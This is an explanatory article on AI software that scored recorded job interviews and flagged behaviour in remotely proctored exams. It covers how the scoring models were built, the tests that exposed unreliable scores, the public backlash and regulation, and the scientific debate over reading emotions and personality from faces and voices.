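# Face, Voice and Behavior Analysis in Job Interviews and Online Exams: The Backlash and What Changed

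## What the software claimed to read from a person

From the mid-2010s, companies sold software that assessed people from webcam footage. Employers used it to score the answers in recorded video interviews, where applicants responded to set questions on camera with no interviewer present. Universities and professional licensing bodies used a different kind for online proctoring, the monitoring of remote exams through webcam, microphone and screen by software, people or both. This software flagged moments of an exam, or the whole session, as possibly suspicious. Both products drew complaints and new laws, and vendors eventually dropped some of the disputed features.

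*A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job* (The Washington Post, 2019) describes Nicolette Vartuli, a University of Connecticut senior who wanted a job in investment banking and was interviewed through software from HireVue, a Utah company that led this market. She researched the system beforehand, kept to the time limit, used positive keywords and "smiled, often and wide". She did not get the job, nobody showed her a score, and she could only guess whether she had looked unfriendly or talked too loudly.

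The Washington Post's *Cheating-detection companies made millions during the pandemic. Now students are fighting back* (2020) opens with Arielle Brown, a junior at North Carolina A&T State University, who took an International Marketing test in September 2020 while a program analyzed her behavior through the webcam. Afterwards her professor sent the class a furious email about a student who had made 776 head and eye movements in six minutes, or a little over two a second. That figure is only a count, and it was the professor who judged it too high and a sign of something worth writing a student up for.

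### One smile, several conclusions

When a webcam records an applicant smiling partway through an answer, what a program can infer from the smile depends on which of four techniques it uses. People on all sides of the dispute have tended to treat the four as the same.

Face detection finds whether and where a face appears in an image. The Future of Privacy Forum's chart *Understanding Facial Detection, Characterization and Recognition Technologies* (2018) pairs each kind of face technology with a question, and for detection the question is whether there is a face in the picture at all. Camera autofocus relies on it. Applied to the smiling applicant, it gives the face's location in the frame but no information about the smile. That is enough to register an empty chair or a second person in the room during an exam.

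Face matching compares two face images to check identity. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, describes the steps: the software detects a face, extracts its distinctive features into a mathematical representation called a template, compares that template with a stored one, and outputs a similarity score. An exam system can use this process to compare the person at the desk with the photo on an ID card. Concluding that they are the same person goes further than detecting a face, and it can be wrong, but a clerk holding the card could check it.

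Facial expression analysis measures movements, such as the corners of the mouth rising or the brow furrowing, regardless of whose face it is. For our applicant, it would record something like a smile of a certain width lasting two seconds, and anyone who replays the video can check this too.

Emotion recognition software labels what a person feels, for example that a job applicant is happy. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the EU's AI Act count concluding that a person is happy as emotion recognition, but not observing that the person is smiling. Replaying the video can confirm the smile but not the happiness, because a polite or nervous smile can look much like a happy one. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a neuroscientist who led a review of more than 1,000 papers on faces and emotion, told The Washington Post that software had become good at telling a smile from a frown but remained poor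 at working out what either one means. People scowl when they are angry, she said, but also when they are concentrating, are confused, or have gas.

Employers wanted to know who would be good at the job, so vendors had to do more than identify emotions. They had to infer a trait such as conscientiousness from an applicant's smile, voice and choice of words, and then predict job performance from that trait. "Affect analysis" is a convenient name for software that draws conclusions about feelings, traits or intentions from face, voice or behavior. Emotion recognition is the part that names a feeling.

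The term "facial recognition" is less helpful. The Congressional Research Service found that it has no universally accepted definition. Some official documents use it for everything above, while the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) leaves out software that sorts faces into categories without identifying anyone. HireVue advertised that it did not use facial recognition, on the ground that it never tried to identify people. The Washington Post's *Rights group files federal complaint against AI-hiring firm HireVue* (2019) reported the response of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington campaign group. EPIC said the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection regulator, applies the term to any technology that analyzes facial geometry to predict expression or emotion. The exam company Proctorio made a similar distinction on its blog,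 between recognizing a person and detecting that a face is present. Both companies had a point under the narrow meaning, but that meaning concerns identity, and Vartuli was not worried about being misidentified.

### Traits in the interview, events in the exam

HireVue's system inferred a person's character from their behavior before a recruiter opened the report. The Washington Post listed some of the headings on the system's report card, including "willingness to learn", "conscientiousness & responsibility" and "personal stability", the last meaning how well someone copes with irritable customers or co-workers. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, the company also said that its assessments would reveal "cognitive ability" and "emotional intelligence". The software then sorted applicants into high, medium and low tiers by "likelihood of success", which it had learned to judge from the employer's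 existing workers.

Proctoring software mostly listed events without interpreting them, such as a student looking away, a second face appearing or the room getting noisy. Proctorio says its gaze detection can identify where a person is looking but not what they are looking at. A student who glances left may be reading notes taped to the wall or staring out of a window while thinking. The gaze data can't distinguish the two, so someone has to look at the recording and decide.

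Vendors of exam-monitoring software insisted that the customer was responsible for judging the behavior it flagged. Proctorio (2021) wrote to US senators that instructors and administrators, not the company, made decisions about exam integrity, based on "objective, human-reviewable evidence". Its competitor ProctorU divided the work in much the same way when it launched an automated service, according to Biometric Update's *ProctorU releases automated AI-based online proctoring solution*. The basic version flagged behavior and gave the customer a recording. Customers who wanted trained proctors to assess the flags had to buy a higher tier.

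Under the European Commission's guidelines on EU law, employers may not use emotion recognition in recruitment. A university may track students' eyes during an online exam to check whether they are looking at unauthorized material, because that does not infer an emotion, but it may not use the same system to detect anxiety.

The line between recording behavior and judging a person's state of mind was less clear than the vendors suggested. Proctorio's software combined flags and "abnormalities", meaning ways a student differed from the rest of the class, into a "suspicion level" that students could not see. That rating gave instructors more than a neutral log of events. Under the Commission's guidelines, the EU ban covers inferring intentions as well as emotions, and a suspicion rating is fairly close to a guess about intentions. The guidelines' exam example covers only eye tracking, so it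 doesn't settle whether the ban applies to such ratings.

### Why critics treated the two together

Despite these differences, the same people attacked both products, often in the same words. EPIC complained about HireVue's secret algorithms in 2019 and made nearly the same case against exam software a year later. John Davisson of EPIC told Voice of San Diego that proctoring firms made "pretty remarkable claims" on the basis of opaque algorithms, and that students could not opt out.

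The lack of an opt-out is probably the strongest link between job interviews and online exams. An applicant who refuses a video interview may no longer be considered. Balash, Kim and colleagues surveyed 102 students for *Examining the Examiners* (2021). An instructor or institution had required the proctoring in 97 percent of the remotely proctored exams the students reported. The sample was small and recruited online, but there is little reason to think that students elsewhere had much more choice. According to the Commission, the EU ban covers both work and education because in each, one party holds much more power than the other.

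Both products also compared people with a norm. HireVue compared applicants with the employer's current staff, while exam software often compared students with the rest of the class or just a general idea of how a test taker behaves. Marketplace's *With schools online, software to catch students cheating is big business* described systems that tracked how often students moved their heads or eyes and had teachers review anything unusual. Someone whose accent, disability or habits of concentration set them apart could therefore do badly under either system without being a worse employee or a cheat.

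HireVue pointed out that employers could still pursue applicants in the bottom tier, and Proctorio said responsibility for the result lay with the instructor. In practice, people often deferred to the software. Hilton's head of recruitment told The Washington Post that recruiters rarely needed to look beyond the applicants the system had ranked highly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, noted that by ProctorU's own research few instructors watched the video behind a flag. If nobody watches the recording, flagging an event is little different from accusing the student.

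Grouping the products together hides important differences. Barrett's point about smiles and happiness is a strong objection to a personality score based partly on facial movements. It has almost no bearing on whether looking off-screen for thirty seconds is a useful sign of cheating, which depends on how often honest students do it too. Applicants and students also learned of the judgment in different ways. A rejected applicant typically heard only that they had been rejected. A flagged student could face an accusation, which is far more frightening but gives the student something specific to answer.

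### Why employers and universities bought it

Employers' first reason for using the software was the number of applicants. Loren Larsen, HireVue's chief technology officer, said that when 1,000 people apply for one job, 999 of them will be rejected whether or not the company uses AI. Hilton had used the system on thousands of applicants for call-center and reservation jobs, and its executives credited the automated interviews with cutting average hiring time from six weeks to five days. Unilever, the consumer goods company, credited HireVue with helping to save 100,000 hours of interviewing and about $1 million in recruiting costs a year. Smaller organizations used it too. Re:work, a Chicago nonprofit that trains unemployed people for technology jobs, chose trainees with the assessment after many in earlier groups had burned out.

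These are the customers' own figures, and they measure speed and cost, not the quality of the people hired. Some of the savings came from recording the interviews rather than scoring them, since a recruiter can watch a recorded answer at any time and skip to the next one without an algorithm. Goldman Sachs used HireVue's recordings but not its automated assessments. By 2019 more than 700 companies had used the video software and just over 100 had used the AI assessments, so most customers apparently found the recordings worth buying on their own.

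The second reason was that human interviewers are not very good either. "Humans are inconsistent by nature," said Nathan Mondragon, HireVue's chief industrial-organizational psychologist, and Larsen added that people lose out on jobs all the time over their looks or their shoes. This is a serious argument, and critics who compared the software with an ideal interviewer did not really answer it. But a program can treat every applicant the same way and still measure something that has no bearing on the job. Whether HireVue's measurements were relevant to the job is a question of validity, meaning how far the evidence supports reading a score as the thing it is said to measure.

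Universities had less time to decide. In a poll covered by Campus Technology's *Survey* (2020), 90 percent of US institutions turned to some form of emergency distance education to finish the spring 2020 term. Exams moved online too, and instructors who had relied on a supervised room no longer had one. Balash and colleagues cite a 2020 poll by EDUCAUSE, a higher-education technology association, in which more than half of institutions already used remote proctoring and another 23 percent were planning or considering it. Proctorio told Motherboard that it had proctored more than 20 million exams in 2020, triple the number for 2019.

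The number of exams helps to explain why software did so much of the watching. Proctorio's chief executive, Mike Olsen, told Recode in 2020 that the company had fewer than 100 employees and did not need "humans in call centers". If 100 people divided twenty million exams among themselves, each would have 200,000 to watch.

The purchases came from a fear that unsupervised exams would make grades worthless. Olsen warned of a "corona diploma" that employers might not trust. The evidence was mixed. Balash and colleagues review one study that found more dishonesty in online courses than in classrooms at the same university, and another that found about as much cheating in online classes as in ordinary supervised exams. A third found that students scored 10 to 20 percent higher on online psychology exams without proctoring. Proctoring may have stopped people from cheating, or being watched may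 have made honest students do worse.

Some instructors who used online proctoring recognized that it was intrusive. *Educators' Perspectives of Using (or Not Using) Online Exam Proctoring* (2023) quotes one who called it "somewhat invasive but that is offset by exam integrity". Others in the study were uncomfortable with the tools.

### The sequence of events

Proctorio and Examity were founded in 2013, and HireVue added automated scoring to its video interviews in 2014. ProctorU, which already sold live human proctoring, launched an automated service in 2017. EPIC complained to the FTC about HireVue in November 2019, and thousands of students signed petitions against proctoring contracts in 2020 as exams moved online. HireVue stopped analyzing applicants' faces in March 2020 but did not announce the change until January 2021, according to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*.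 In May 2021, ProctorU said it would stop selling software-only proctoring. The AI Act's first prohibitions, including the EU's ban on inferring emotions at work and in education, have applied since February 2, 2025, according to Marassi's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025). Proctorio still says that its product uses AI to identify potentially suspicious behavior and that it makes no automated decisions.

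## How a recorded interview became a score

An applicant who took a scored HireVue interview in 2019 answered about half a dozen set questions on camera in around half an hour. Most of the work behind the score had happened before anyone applied. *Train, Validate, Re-train* (Larsen, 2018), a post on the company's blog, described the process. HireVue's industrial-organizational psychologists, who specialize in behavior at work, first studied the job and decided which competencies it required. They then designed questions that would let applicants show those competencies, although The Washington Post reported that the employer decided what to ask. The psychologists also picked a measure of success in the job, such as sales against quota, customer satisfaction, time spent on each call or an annual performance review.

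HireVue then needed people whose success it could already measure, usually the employer's current staff in the same job, who took the interview themselves. Larsen wrote that job candidates could serve too, but only those who were hired would have performance records. HireVue trained a model to predict each person's performance figure from the recorded answers, then tested it for bias. After launch, the model scored real applicants, and recruiters could replay the recordings alongside the scores.

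The models differed because the questions, the staff and the measure of success differed. Kevin Parker, HireVue's chief executive, told SHRM in 2021 that the company had thousands of models and that they were not interchangeable. HireVue also sold pre-built assessments, which suited employers with too few staff to train a model on.

### From the recording to numbers

HireVue's scored interviews now use only the transcript, according to its *AI Readiness Guide*, but the software used to measure the face and voice as well. The facial measurements ended in 2020, while pauses and tone of voice were still small factors in the model in early 2021, HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told SHRM. HireVue's figures for the number of measurements vary widely. EPIC quoted "tens of thousands of data points" per interview, an older HireVue help page put the number at around 25,000, and Nathan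 Mondragon, the company's chief psychologist, told The Washington Post it could reach 500,000.

These numbers are less impressive than they sound. Half an hour of video at 30 frames a second contains 54,000 frames, so nine or ten measurements per frame would add up to half a million without revealing much more than a few well-chosen measurements. HireVue may also have been counting different things. The company said publicly that tens of thousands of factors were available when it designed a model, and that the model used only those it had found to predict performance in that job.

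The best guide to what HireVue might have measured is a patent it applied for in 2014, the year it launched automated scoring. The patent, *Model-driven candidate sorting* (Larsen and Taylor, 2015), proposed converting speech to text and counting grammar errors, filler words and difficult words. The audio would be analyzed for gaps between phrases and signs of moods such as nervousness or motivation, and the video for facial expression, eye movement, heart rate and background clutter. The patent also listed the applicant's browser, email provider and typing speed. Companies patent many things they never build, so the working product may not have used all of these measurements. The older help page confirms the main categories: words, tone of voice, speech rate, facial expressions and eye movements.

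Mondragon said that "Facial Action Units", a standard way of coding facial muscle movements, could make up 29 percent of a person's score, with words and voice making up the rest. According to EPIC, HireVue put the share at 10 to 30 percent. Yet HireVue's statement described expressions as "a very small percentage of the characteristics reviewed". These accounts can both be true, since a few characteristics can determine a large share of the score, but an applicant who read only the statement would have badly underestimated how much their expressions might matter.

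A 29 percent share of the score also doesn't mean that the face supplied 29 percent of the accuracy. If people tend to smile while saying friendly things, the system gives points for the smile when the words have already shown the same thing. Zuloaga said that what people say and what their faces do often "align closely".

HireVue denied using facial recognition, a denial that EPIC disputed, but said in the same statement that its assessments used "expression recognition technology to study facial expressions". That description leaves open what the software inferred from the expressions. Zuloaga described the inputs as muscle movements such as smiling or furrowing the brow, and measuring those is only facial expression analysis. The Washington Post reported that the system used such movements to determine how excited someone seemed about a task or how they would behave around angry customers,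 which is affect analysis. A model could in principle predict sales figures directly from smiles, without estimating excitement. HireVue disclosed too little about its algorithms for outsiders to tell whether its software included that step, and The Washington Post found that the company itself did not always know how the system had identified a "future top performer".

### What the model learned from current staff

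Larsen and Taylor arranged the training data as a table. Each row is a person and each column is one measurement, such as the number of filler words. A separate list holds each person's result on whatever the employer wants to predict. In the simplest version, the software looks for a weight *w* for each measurement *x*, so that the sum

predicted result = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

comes as close as possible to the results already known. An applicant's own measurements then go into the same formula. The patent also allowed for more complicated models, including neural networks, but they all do this basic job of fitting past results.

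A model fitted to 25,000 measurements for each of, say, 300 employees has far more weights to set than results to check them against, so many sets of weights will match the employees' results perfectly by chance. The usual remedy is to reduce the number of measurements and then test the model on people whose data was not used to fit it. Larsen wrote that HireVue tested whether each model predicted performance accurately, but he gave no sample sizes or accuracy figures.

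The other difficulty, that the data came only from people who had been hired, would remain even with a very large staff. HireVue told customers that it compared applicants with "top performers for the same position". Comparing them only with top performers would not work very well, because a trait that all the top performers share is no use if the weak performers share it too. Larsen told The Washington Post that the staff who took the assessment were "the entire spectrum, from high to low achievers", which is better but still leaves out people who were never hired. If a bank had for years hired only confident talkers, its data would contain almost no evidence of how a quiet person would do in the job, but the formula would still score quiet applicants.

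*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) examined the public claims of 18 companies selling algorithmic assessments and found that eight, including HireVue, built models from a client's past and current employees. The paper argued that this inherently favors applicants who resemble the people already there. Employee data also leave out rejected candidates, and *What does it mean to 'solve' the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards, 2019) pointed out that without them it is impossible to tell how many suitable people the system wrongly turned away.

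Past preferences can also enter through the measure of success. HireVue's statement said that the software predicted job performance and "does not predict hiring manager opinion". That is a fair description of a model that predicts sales or call times, but not of one that predicts annual performance reviews, which were also on Larsen's list, because a review is largely a manager's opinion. Raghavan and colleagues cite research finding that job evaluations can be biased against minorities, and a model that accurately predicts such evaluations will reproduce any bias in them.

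Larsen and Taylor went further in the patent, saying that the software could be trained to predict an interviewer's score from 1 to 5, a reviewer's yes, no or maybe, or whether the person got the job. They also described building a separate model for each evaluator. Any of these would teach the software to copy hiring decisions, although HireVue's statement suggests that it did not sell its assessments on that basis.

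HireVue did come to use a different kind of human rating. On a help page written after it had stopped scoring video, the company said that trained behavioral analysts had rated several thousand answers for each competency, and that it had used those ratings to train the model. This dilutes the prejudices of any single manager. But the score then predicts what trained raters would think of an answer, and someone still has to show that their opinions are related to the job.

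These problems aren't unique to software. Raghavan and colleagues conceded that nobody can define an objective measure of a good employee, and that interviewers also rely on subjective judgments and uneven experience. Unilever reported that HireVue had steered its managers away from hiring "mini-mes" and raised what it called "diversity hires" by about 16 percent. Critics would predict the opposite, but the figure is Unilever's own and doesn't separate the effect of the scoring from the effect of interviewing a wider pool of people on video.

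### Removing bias from the model

HireVue's main safeguard was a test for adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower pass rate for one protected group than for another. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb US regulators use, a pass rate below 80 percent of another group's is a warning sign. If 50 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women pass an assessment, for example, the women's rate is 72 percent of the men's. When a model failed this test, HireVue looked for the measurements responsible, removed them, retrained the model and tested it again.

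Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues recount HireVue's own example, in which the top performers in a technical support job speak slowly and men do so more often than women. HireVue would then remove speaking speed from the model. Larsen claimed that this reduced accuracy only slightly because so many other data points were available.

Having so much data is also a reason to worry, because other measurements can carry the same information as the one removed. HireVue's later method took this into account. The company described using the interview data to predict a person's demographic group, then dropping or reducing whatever gave the group away. This seems sensible, but it only works because the data do reveal the group, which is hard to reconcile with the company's assurance that the model "never notices" age, gender or race.

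A related HireVue patent described a way to build fairness into training. Training normally minimizes a model's total error over everyone, so a large group counts for more than a small one. The proposed method would calculate the error separately for each group, adjust for group size, add the results and include a penalty if the model broke the four-fifths rule. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues considered the proposal too abstract to evaluate and noted that HireVue had published no validation of it. They also warned that each extra term weakens the influence of the others and can make a model harder to train.

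All these checks depend on knowing which group people belong to. Zuloaga acknowledged in Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) that it was harder to tell whether the system was biased by income or education, or whether a stutter could affect it. A model can also pass the four-fifths test without being good at finding capable workers, as a lottery would.

### Sorting applicants into tiers

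According to Larsen's 2018 account, recruiters saw a score for each candidate. Parker said in 2021 that employers generally saw groups of candidates instead. The later help pages describe something in between. They probably give a fair idea of how the sorting worked, although they date from after facial analysis ended.

The headline score on those pages is a percentile, so a score of 75 means the interview did better than 75 percent of the others for the same position. By default, HireVue colored the bottom third red, the middle third yellow and the top third green, but employers could move the boundaries. An applicant's tier therefore depended on who else had applied, and the same answers scored by the same model could be green at one employer and red at another.

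Larsen had called the scores "decision support" for recruiters, who would choose whom to take forward. But according to HireVue's help page, customers often set the system to advance or reject people automatically by score. HireVue also told customers that successful employees could appear in the bottom tier, though less often. It told recruiters who disagreed with a score that the model was better than human evaluators because it was "non-biased". Further down the page, it acknowledged that the model might be wrong, or that an answer full of technical detail might be too unusual for it to score properly. An employer that automatically rejected everyone in the bottom tier would not have found out whether either had happened.

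### What happened when journalists tried the software

HireVue declined to open its system to an independent audit when The Washington Post asked in 2019, though it said it was exploring the idea. Journalists had more success examining smaller vendors' systems.

In February 2021 the Bavarian public broadcaster BR published a test of Retorio, a Munich startup whose software rated applicants on the Big Five personality traits. These include conscientiousness and neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel bad. Retorio's founders had told Munich Startup that a short video was enough to reliably recognize important personality traits. BR had actors repeat an interview with small changes to their clothes, camera or background. Quartz reported that when one actress put on glasses, her conscientiousness score fell by nearly 10 points. The software rated an actor significantly less neurotic when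 he had a bookshelf behind him. According to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*, it also rated the actress much less neurotic when she wore a headscarf.

That last change might have helped her, at least in most jobs, but a favorable change is no better evidence that the software measured her personality than an unfavorable one. Retorio had advertised profiles that ignored gender, age and ethnicity, and a headscarf is often a sign of religion. Retorio's *Template interal Employees*, a model letter for clients to send to their staff, suggests one possible explanation. It promised a view of applicants "through the eyes of several 1000 recruiters". If the software learned from people's impressions of one another, it would also have learned their reactions to glasses and bookshelves. Christoph Hohenberger, Retorio's managing director, said that he did not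 know the details of BR's method, and that the product was an aid to recruiters, not an automatic filter.

In a second test, for MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found* (2021), journalists posted a fake job for an office administrator and researcher on two platforms, MyInterview and Curious Thing, and chose the traits of their ideal candidate. One of them, Hilke Schellmann, then applied. Curious Thing interviewed her by phone, and when she answered normally, it gave her 8.5 out of 9 for English competency. She took the interview again, answering every question by reading aloud the German Wikipedia entry on psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, and scored 6 out of 9 for English. She tried once more in German and got another 6.

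She gave MyInterview the same German text. It returned a personality assessment and rated her a 73 percent match for the job, which put her in the top half of the people the journalists had asked to apply. The software had transcribed her German as English, beginning "So humidity is desk a beat-up. Sociology, does it iron?" Clayton Donnelly, a psychologist working with MyInterview, said the algorithm had assessed her personality from her voice, not from what she said. If so, the content of her answers did not affect the assessment, which most employers can't have expected when they chose interview questions. Fred Oswald, a professor of industrial-organizational psychology at Rice University, said intonation was not a fair, reliable or valid basis for hiring. Curious Thing's co-founder, Han Xu, said nobody had tried its system in German before and called the result "an extremely valuable data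 point".

HireVue had at least planned for this. Its later help page lists an unexpected language as one cause of an "Insufficient Data Error", which leaves the interview without a score. That is clearly a better result than 73 percent for an interview the software cannot understand.

The BR test bears on reliability, or whether the same person giving the same performance gets about the same score. Glasses and bookshelves have no obvious connection with conscientiousness or neuroticism, so scores that move with them are partly measuring something else. To judge how serious a 10-point drop is, one would also want to know how much the score varies when an actress repeats the interview under the same conditions. If it regularly varies by 8 points, the glasses hardly matter, but the software is unreliable even when nothing changes.

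Curious Thing's software gave a score of 6 twice, and it was wrong both times because someone reading German aloud has demonstrated no English. This one example is enough to establish a failure of validity, even though the scores were consistent. The 73 percent match is harder to interpret because there is no correct figure to compare it with.

None of these tests can show whether the scores predicted job performance, because they involved only a handful of people, the actors and the journalist, who never did the jobs. A score that changes when someone puts on glasses could still, averaged over thousands of applicants, pick out slightly better workers than chance would. In standard test theory, the correlation between a score and an outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so a score with a reliability of 0.5 cannot correlate with performance by more than about 0.7.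 A score that unreliable could therefore be useful or worthless. Finding out would require scoring a large number of applicants, hiring them without looking at the scores, and later comparing the scores with how well they did the work.

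## Whether faces and voices predict job performance

Using personality scores based on people's faces to predict job performance relies on four inferences. The software has to recognize an expression, such as a smile, from the movement of facial muscles. The smile has to reflect a feeling, such as happiness. That feeling, shown during half an hour of answers, has to reflect a lasting trait, such as friendliness. Finally, friendlier people have to do the job better.

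Each imperfect step in such a chain weakens the overall relationship. A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two things go together. It is 0 when there is no straight-line relationship and 1 when one thing follows the other exactly. If these four steps are the only link between facial movements and job performance, and each relationship is a straight line, the overall correlation is the product of the four. Four steps of 0.7 each, which would be very good for psychology, give an overall correlation of only 0.24.

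A vendor can also predict sales figures directly from smiles, without first inferring character. The meaning of a smile then doesn't matter, as long as applicants who smile go on to sell more. But HireVue also reported on applicants' character, so both the direct predictions and the inferences through character need evidence.

### Recognizing the expression

Researchers describe faces with the Facial Action Coding System, which gives a number to each visible movement. Pulling up the corners of the lips is 12, for example, and lowering the brow is 4. The system doesn't assign feelings to these movements. Trained people code a video frame by frame, and reliability between experts approaches 0.80 for individual movements.

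Software codes facial movements well under good conditions. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), reported that programs matched expert coders more than 90 percent of the time on laboratory images, in which people posed facing the camera in good light with nothing covering their faces. In a 2017 contest, 38 programs trained on a million images coded less controlled pictures, and accuracy fell below 83 percent. Even that figure overstates how well they did, because most movements are absent from any given picture, so a program that always answered "absent" would usually be right. A stricter measure, which combines the share of a program's detections that are correct with the share of real movements it finds, was below 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1.

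The conditions for an applicant at a desk with a lamp behind them fall somewhere between those of the laboratory and the contest. The technology has had years to improve since these results, but they date from when HireVue was scoring faces. Even so, this is the soundest step in the process, since anyone can check it against the video.

### From expression to emotion

Most of the scientific argument is about the next step, inferring emotions from faces. Barrett and colleagues reviewed research on the six most studied emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They asked whether people make the expected face when they feel the emotion, whether they make it only then, and whether the pattern holds across cultures.

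People make the facial expression expected for an emotion more often than chance would predict, but most of the time they don't. One analysis the review relied on pooled 76 studies with 4,487 participants. The expected expression appeared in 22 percent of emotional episodes on average, and in 11 to 35 percent for individual emotions. The correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of the emotion averaged 0.31.

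Accounts of the findings differ on how often angry people scowl. Barrett put it at about 25 percent in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, while Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* gave 30 percent. Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions* gave about 35 percent, but included partial scowls. At any of these rates, software that looks for scowls would miss anger most of the time.

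Software that reads scowls as anger would also find anger that isn't there. Most studies didn't report how often people make a face without feeling the matching emotion, so nobody can calculate how much a scowl should count as evidence. Suppose an applicant is angry in 40 of the 1,000 moments in a recorded interview. If she scowls in a quarter of those 40, that makes 10 scowls. If she also scowls in 5 percent of the other 960, because she is concentrating or can't hear the question, that makes another 48. Only 10 of her 58 scowls would then come from anger.

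Smiles have the same problem. Scientists long treated the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, as the sign of real happiness. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, in which only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 winners smiled this way. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did. Job applicants also have an audience. Nicolette Vartuli had read about HireVue's system before she smiled through her interview, so her smile was evidence of preparation at least as much as of mood.

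How much people from different cultures agree about the emotion a face shows depends heavily on how researchers ask. In the best-known experiments, people see a posed face and choose from a short list of emotion words, and they mostly agree that a scowl is anger. They agree less when they can use their own words. People also label scowling faces "determined" or "puzzled" when researchers offer those options.

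Studies in remote societies, whose members have had less exposure to Western films and photographs, are the strongest test of whether expressions are universal. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea consistently read a wide-eyed, gasping face, which supposedly expresses fear, as a threat. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies in northern Tanzania that found little evidence of universal emotion perception. Hadza participants who chose their own labels called scowling faces angry 65 percent of the time, well above chance, but they often used the same word for frowning, gasping and nose-wrinkled faces. All of this research is about how people interpret faces, and in 2019 Barrett and colleagues could not find any study that had measured what the faces of people in remote societies do during emotional events.

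Researchers also have no independent way to check what someone is feeling. Heart rate, sweating and brain activity don't distinguish one emotion from another consistently across studies, so researchers rely on asking people how they feel or asking others to guess. When a company calls its emotion recognition accurate, it usually means the software's output matches labels that people assigned.

### The case for shared expressions

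Many emotion scientists disagree with Barrett about how much facial expressions have in common across cultures. Their research tradition dates to experiments in Papua New Guinea in the 1960s and 1970s. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a 2026 review, describes how members of a preliterate group showed the face they would make if, for example, their child had died. American participants recognized these expressions with high accuracy, and the Papua New Guineans recognized expressions posed by Americans.

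Newer work uses much larger samples. Cowen and colleagues applied machine learning to footage of real-world behavior and found 16 facial expressions that occur in similar contexts worldwide (MindBlog, *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, 2020). *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) analyzed 45,231 videos of people's reactions, mainly in North America, Europe and Japan. Facial expressions predicted at least 12 dimensions of what people felt, despite very large differences between individuals. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024) found 12 emotion concepts, including anger, boredom and triumph, whose expressions had the same meaning in all six countries studied.

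Defenders have also made concessions. In *Debate*, an exchange between rival theorists, Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they look for signals in the voice, gaze, posture and touch as well. Their theory is more plausible than one that relies on faces alone, but harder to apply to a webcam recording of someone's head and shoulders.

The two sides have drawn opposite conclusions from the same numbers. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) found that emotions and the full expected expressions occurred together with an average effect size of 0.13, or 0.23 when partial expressions were included. The intensity of the emotion and the intensity of the expression had a correlation of 0.30. The paper concluded that emotions do not reliably produce their predicted faces. A published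 reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), argued that the association was up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and that the analysis had left out studies that would have made the association larger.

Both readings are reasonable because they answer different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable support for the theory that emotions influence faces. But squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that the other accounts for, so 0.30 leaves 91 percent unexplained, which is a lot of room for error in judging a single applicant. The large studies of shared expressions don't solve this problem, since a pattern that is clear across 45,000 videos can be a weak guide to any one of them.

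Context might make facial expressions easier to interpret. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* describes actors who posed for photographs in response to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, they portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderately consistent and distinctive faces. Viewers also judged the faces differently when they knew the scenario. An interview program could in principle take account of the question an applicant was answering, but it would still have very little information about why the applicant was smiling.

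### From emotion to trait, and from trait to job

Software that infers a trait from an interview uses half an hour of behavior to judge something that is supposed to last for years. Someone who looks tense while recording answers alone may be tense only in that situation. To tell whether the tension is a lasting trait, the software would need several samples of the person's behavior in different situations, which an employer screening thousands of applicants doesn't have.

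Academic researchers have mostly tested whether software can infer personality directly from interview behavior, without first identifying emotions. In the most thorough early attempt, *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (2022), Hickman, Bosch and colleagues built models of the Big Five personality traits from what people said, how they sounded and what their faces and bodies did. They tested the models within and across three sets of mock interviews with 1,073 participants in total. Testing across sets matters because a model can perform well on people like those it was trained on and fail on others.

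The results depended on whether the models had learned from participants' own reports of their personalities or from interviewers' ratings. According to the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology's *Research Brief of Hickman et al.'s (2022) Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, the study provided some evidence of validity for the models that had learned from interviewers' ratings.

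An observer who watches an interview and calls someone conscientious is giving an impression, and a model trained on such ratings learns to reproduce it. That can be useful if the observers are good judges, but they are also likely to be swayed by an accent, an expensive-looking room or a pleasant face. For *Beyond traditional interviews*, 710 people answered eight questions meant to bring out extraversion and conscientiousness, and researchers collected ratings of their attractiveness as well as their personality. Such data can be used to check whether a personality score partly reflects attractiveness. Newer studies test general-purpose language models in the same role. *Can large language models assess personality from asynchronous video interviews?* evaluated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and warned that models not built for the task could bring their own risks and biases.

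Personality predicts job performance, which is one reason Hickman and colleagues chose to study it. But the relationship is modest even with personality questionnaires, and a guess from a video is a less direct measure.

By 2019, HireVue was telling customers that its assessments would reveal cognitive ability. In 2025, *Are Automated Video Interviews Smart Enough?* (Hickman, Tay and Woo) was still critically evaluating whether automated video interviews could assess it.

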